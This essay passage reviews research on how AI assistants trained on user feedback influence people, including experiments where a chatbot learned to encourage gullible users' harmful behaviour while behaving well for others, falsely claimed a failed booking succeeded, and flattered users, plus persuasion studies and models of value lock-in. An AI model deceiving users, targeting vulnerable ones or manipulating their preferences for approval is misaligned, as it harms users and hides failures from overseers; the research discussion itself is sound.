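*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and other AI models played the users. In some conversations, the user wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked being encouraged. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging these users.

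The model learned to give harmful encouragement even when few users rewarded it. In one version of the experiment, only 2 per cent of the simulated users rated such encouragement highly, and their descriptions contained signs that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the other 98 per cent proper advice. An average over all users would hardly reveal this, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

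In another setting, the chatbot got an error when it tried to book a ticket. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and began to discourage the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user was sure about New York in that weather. Elster's fox talks himself out of wanting the grapes he can't reach, but here the chatbot tried to change the users' preferences.

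These users were simulated, and the researchers had designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. But OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025. It withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model flattered people. The company later said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

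People can also rate a chatbot more highly when it misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. The chatbot could substantially raise or lower their belief. They rated it as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy, and afterwards they trusted AI more. Developers who trained a chatbot on those ratings would be rewarding it for arguing for conspiracies. However, later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

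*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which a chatbot tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. It made people less confident of their views, for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could make them more confident. This is some reassurance about flattering chatbots, which one might expect to make people surer of their political views. But agreement may still do harm by leaving a mistake uncorrected, as when an assistant tells the cleaner that he is right not to bother about money.

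### One open conversation against eight weeks of hints

A chatbot that openly sets out to persuade can be very effective. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems beat professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts had researched the issues and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Their advantage seems to have come from supplying a lot of information quickly, since coached experts could tie with an AI system that had to write at human speed and length.

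People also seem to resist persuasion less when they think it comes from a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it.

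An assistant that changes its users as a side effect of training would probably not tell them it was debating them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to this situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

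| | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent change in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect on attitudes. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly notes that AI has strong persuasive effects in studies, but that evidence of persuasion on a comparable scale outside studies is lacking.

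This is good evidence that a chatbot can't quietly reverse people's political views in two months. But it is less useful for judging the effect of the woman's videos. The chatbot argued against what people thought, while a system trained on approval is more likely to agree with them. It also argued only when the policy came up, whereas an assistant that plans someone's evenings influences them every day. And people may defend an opinion on taxes more firmly than a habit they have never thought about.

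### What short experiments cannot show

An eight-week experiment that finds an effect of 0.034 standard deviations can't show how large the effect would be after five years. If each further eight weeks had the same effect and none of it wore off, the total would be about 1.1 standard deviations, three times the effect of the open conversation. If people shifted a little and then stopped, the total would stay at 0.034.

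Even a shift a tenth as large could add up to about 0.2 standard deviations over ten years, yet it would be almost impossible to detect in an experiment with a few thousand people. Researchers detected slow change in the East and West German surveys because the two populations had lived under different governments for decades. If nearly everyone uses similar assistants, researchers will have no second population for comparison.

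Random assignment also misses changes that people pass on to one another. If the woman's neighbours all take to videos, the card games will stop, and she will lose them whether or not she uses an assistant. An experiment that compared her with a neighbour in the control group might find no difference. Researchers would have to compare whole towns for years to detect such changes.

### Limits on how far a system may change someone

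Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers can't keep AI systems from influencing preferences and should govern the influence instead. On their account, people have several layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values, and all of these develop through interaction. A system should try to improve a person's well-being, but only within limits on how it may change her. They propose five:

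- It should not create lasting conflict between the layers of her preferences.
- She should be able to endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
- It should not change her preferences too much or too fast.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on factual error would deal with many of the conspiracy conversations. The limit on conflict is more doubtful, because a person can be free of conflict for bad reasons. If the labourer still half wants to go to the evening school, an assistant could make her preferences more coherent by talking her out of it.

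Judging a policy by whether the person endorses it afterwards has the same weakness as the final-reward definition. Kanwal and Tran measure endorsement by the person's preferences at the end of the period, when the woman already likes videos and would give the ten weeks 90 points. She might approve of policy 2 because it made her like videos.

One way to limit how much a system changes a person's preferences is to compare her expected preferences under the system with those under some baseline, and add up the differences over time. This method has two odd consequences. A lasting change keeps adding to the total, so teaching someone to love novels would add more each week, while a brief obsession would soon stop counting. And because the formula compares expected preferences, a system equally likely to make someone much more or much less religious could score zero, although it would change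 her greatly either way. Comparing whole distributions of preferences instead of averages would fix the second problem.

Choosing a baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some systems and a human tutor for an educational one. They admit that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. For the labourer, no intervention means life in the village as it is. A strict limit measured from that baseline would protect her upbringing's influence and restrict only the assistant's.

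### Assistants that keep people as they were

An assistant can also do harm by continuing to act on what a user once told it. Suppose the labourer tells her assistant that school is for other people, and for years it plans her evenings accordingly, while her neighbours start going to the school and enjoying it. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind study this risk in a mathematical model. Each user has an assistant that records her values and pulls her towards those recorded values while the society around her changes.

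In the simplest version, with one user and steady social change, the number of time steps by which she trails her surroundings is

lag = (*α* + *λ*) / (*λw*)

where *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is how fast it updates its record, and *w* is how fast she learns from her surroundings. With the model's standard settings of *α* = 0.1, *λ* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, she trails by 40 steps. Without the assistant's pull, she would trail by 20. If the assistant updated its record four times as fast, she would trail by 25.

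A user may not notice that anything is wrong. In the model, people rely on an assistant more when its record matches their values, and a stronger pull on those values doesn't widen the gap between them and the record in the long run. User and assistant can therefore agree closely while both fall behind, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides any gap between them. In another version of the model, institutions also respond to what people value, so users who change slowly hold institutions back.

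These results come from equations and simulated people, and they depend heavily on the assumption that at any time some set of values suits the surroundings best, and people do worse the further their values are from it. Under that assumption, holding on to old values when society changes can only hurt. A German who still held the liberal values of 1928 in 1938 would count as maladapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity, but their measure of utility doesn't include this.

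Their remedy has the same difficulty. They suggest that an assistant should influence the user less, and update its record faster, when her values are far from what suits her surroundings. But somebody would have to tell the assistant what suits her surroundings, which means choosing a privileged standard. More modestly, an assistant could treat its record as provisional and occasionally ask the labourer whether she still thinks the school isn't for her. Dewey would probably have approved, since he valued habits that stay open to revision.

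### What makes influence acceptable

If every assistant influences its users, the novels and the videos are both cases of influence. They differ partly in how the change comes about. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. An assistant could tell the woman why her sister loves a certain novel and let her try a chapter. If it quietly stopped mentioning the card games, she would have nothing to inspect.

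Colburn's test for covert influence is useful here too. The woman has more reason to trust her preference if she would still want to watch the videos after learning that the assistant had promoted them because they raised its ratings.

But openness isn't enough when the persuader is much faster than the person. The chatbots beat the debaters by supplying more information than people could match, and Tomaino's participants tended not to argue back. Being able to inspect a reason protects a person only if she has the time and inclination to do so. An assistant could help by giving her fewer arguments, including the best one against its suggestion, and leaving the decision for another day.

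People can also agree to a change in advance. A student who signs up for a literature course expects it to alter her tastes, and a patient may see a therapist in order to change his. If the woman had asked for help learning to enjoy reading, policy 2 with novels would be doing what she requested. Consent can't be required for everything, though. If the labourer had to agree before an assistant mentioned the evening school, her old habits could keep her from ever hearing about it. It seems reasonable to require less permission for telling someone about an option than for training her to like it.

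She should also be able to return to what she did before. After ten weeks of novels, she can still play cards if the neighbours are still playing. If she has tried both since and prefers the novels, her preference is better evidence of what is good for her than a score she gave while her preferences were changing. With the videos, she might need a few weeks without them before her answer was useful evidence.

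### Who decides

The user is the obvious person to decide, but what she wants at one time may conflict with what she wants at another. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant obeys, her first request was pointless, but if it refuses, it overrules what she wants now. She could reduce the conflict by telling the assistant at the start how to handle a change of mind, for example by making her wait a day, but her earlier self would still have some power over her later one.

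Many of the decisions are not hers. Kanwal and Tran leave open how much influence to allow, how fast it may work, which baseline to use and how to measure any of this, and they say that these choices involve values as well as facts. By default, the company that builds the assistant will make them. It earns money when people keep using the assistant, so it has an interest in judging their new tastes generously. Even a company without that interest might make its users more alike. In an extension of their model, Tomašev and colleagues find that differences between communities weaken when a developer sets values centrally.

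*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that arrangements lose legitimacy when the people they affect have no effective say in them. It also notes that a developer can change a model in days, while laws and customs take months or years to respond. A public body might still be discussing the first version of an assistant after the fifth has changed what people expect from it.

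A late vote wouldn't settle the matter either. As in the region of farms and factory towns, people might come to support whichever arrangement they had lived under, and here the assistants would have helped produce that support. It would be better to agree on the limits before a system is widely used, have people who don't profit from it check its effects, and keep asking for the views of those who use it little or not at all. None of these people would be free of influence, but the same company wouldn't have shaped all of their preferences.

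The assistant's memory could also help the woman. In the tenth week, it could show her that in the first week she said she wanted to spend Thursdays playing cards with the neighbours. She might then put the phone away and go next door. If she says instead that she has changed her mind, the record won't show whether she learned something about her evenings or only got used to the videos.
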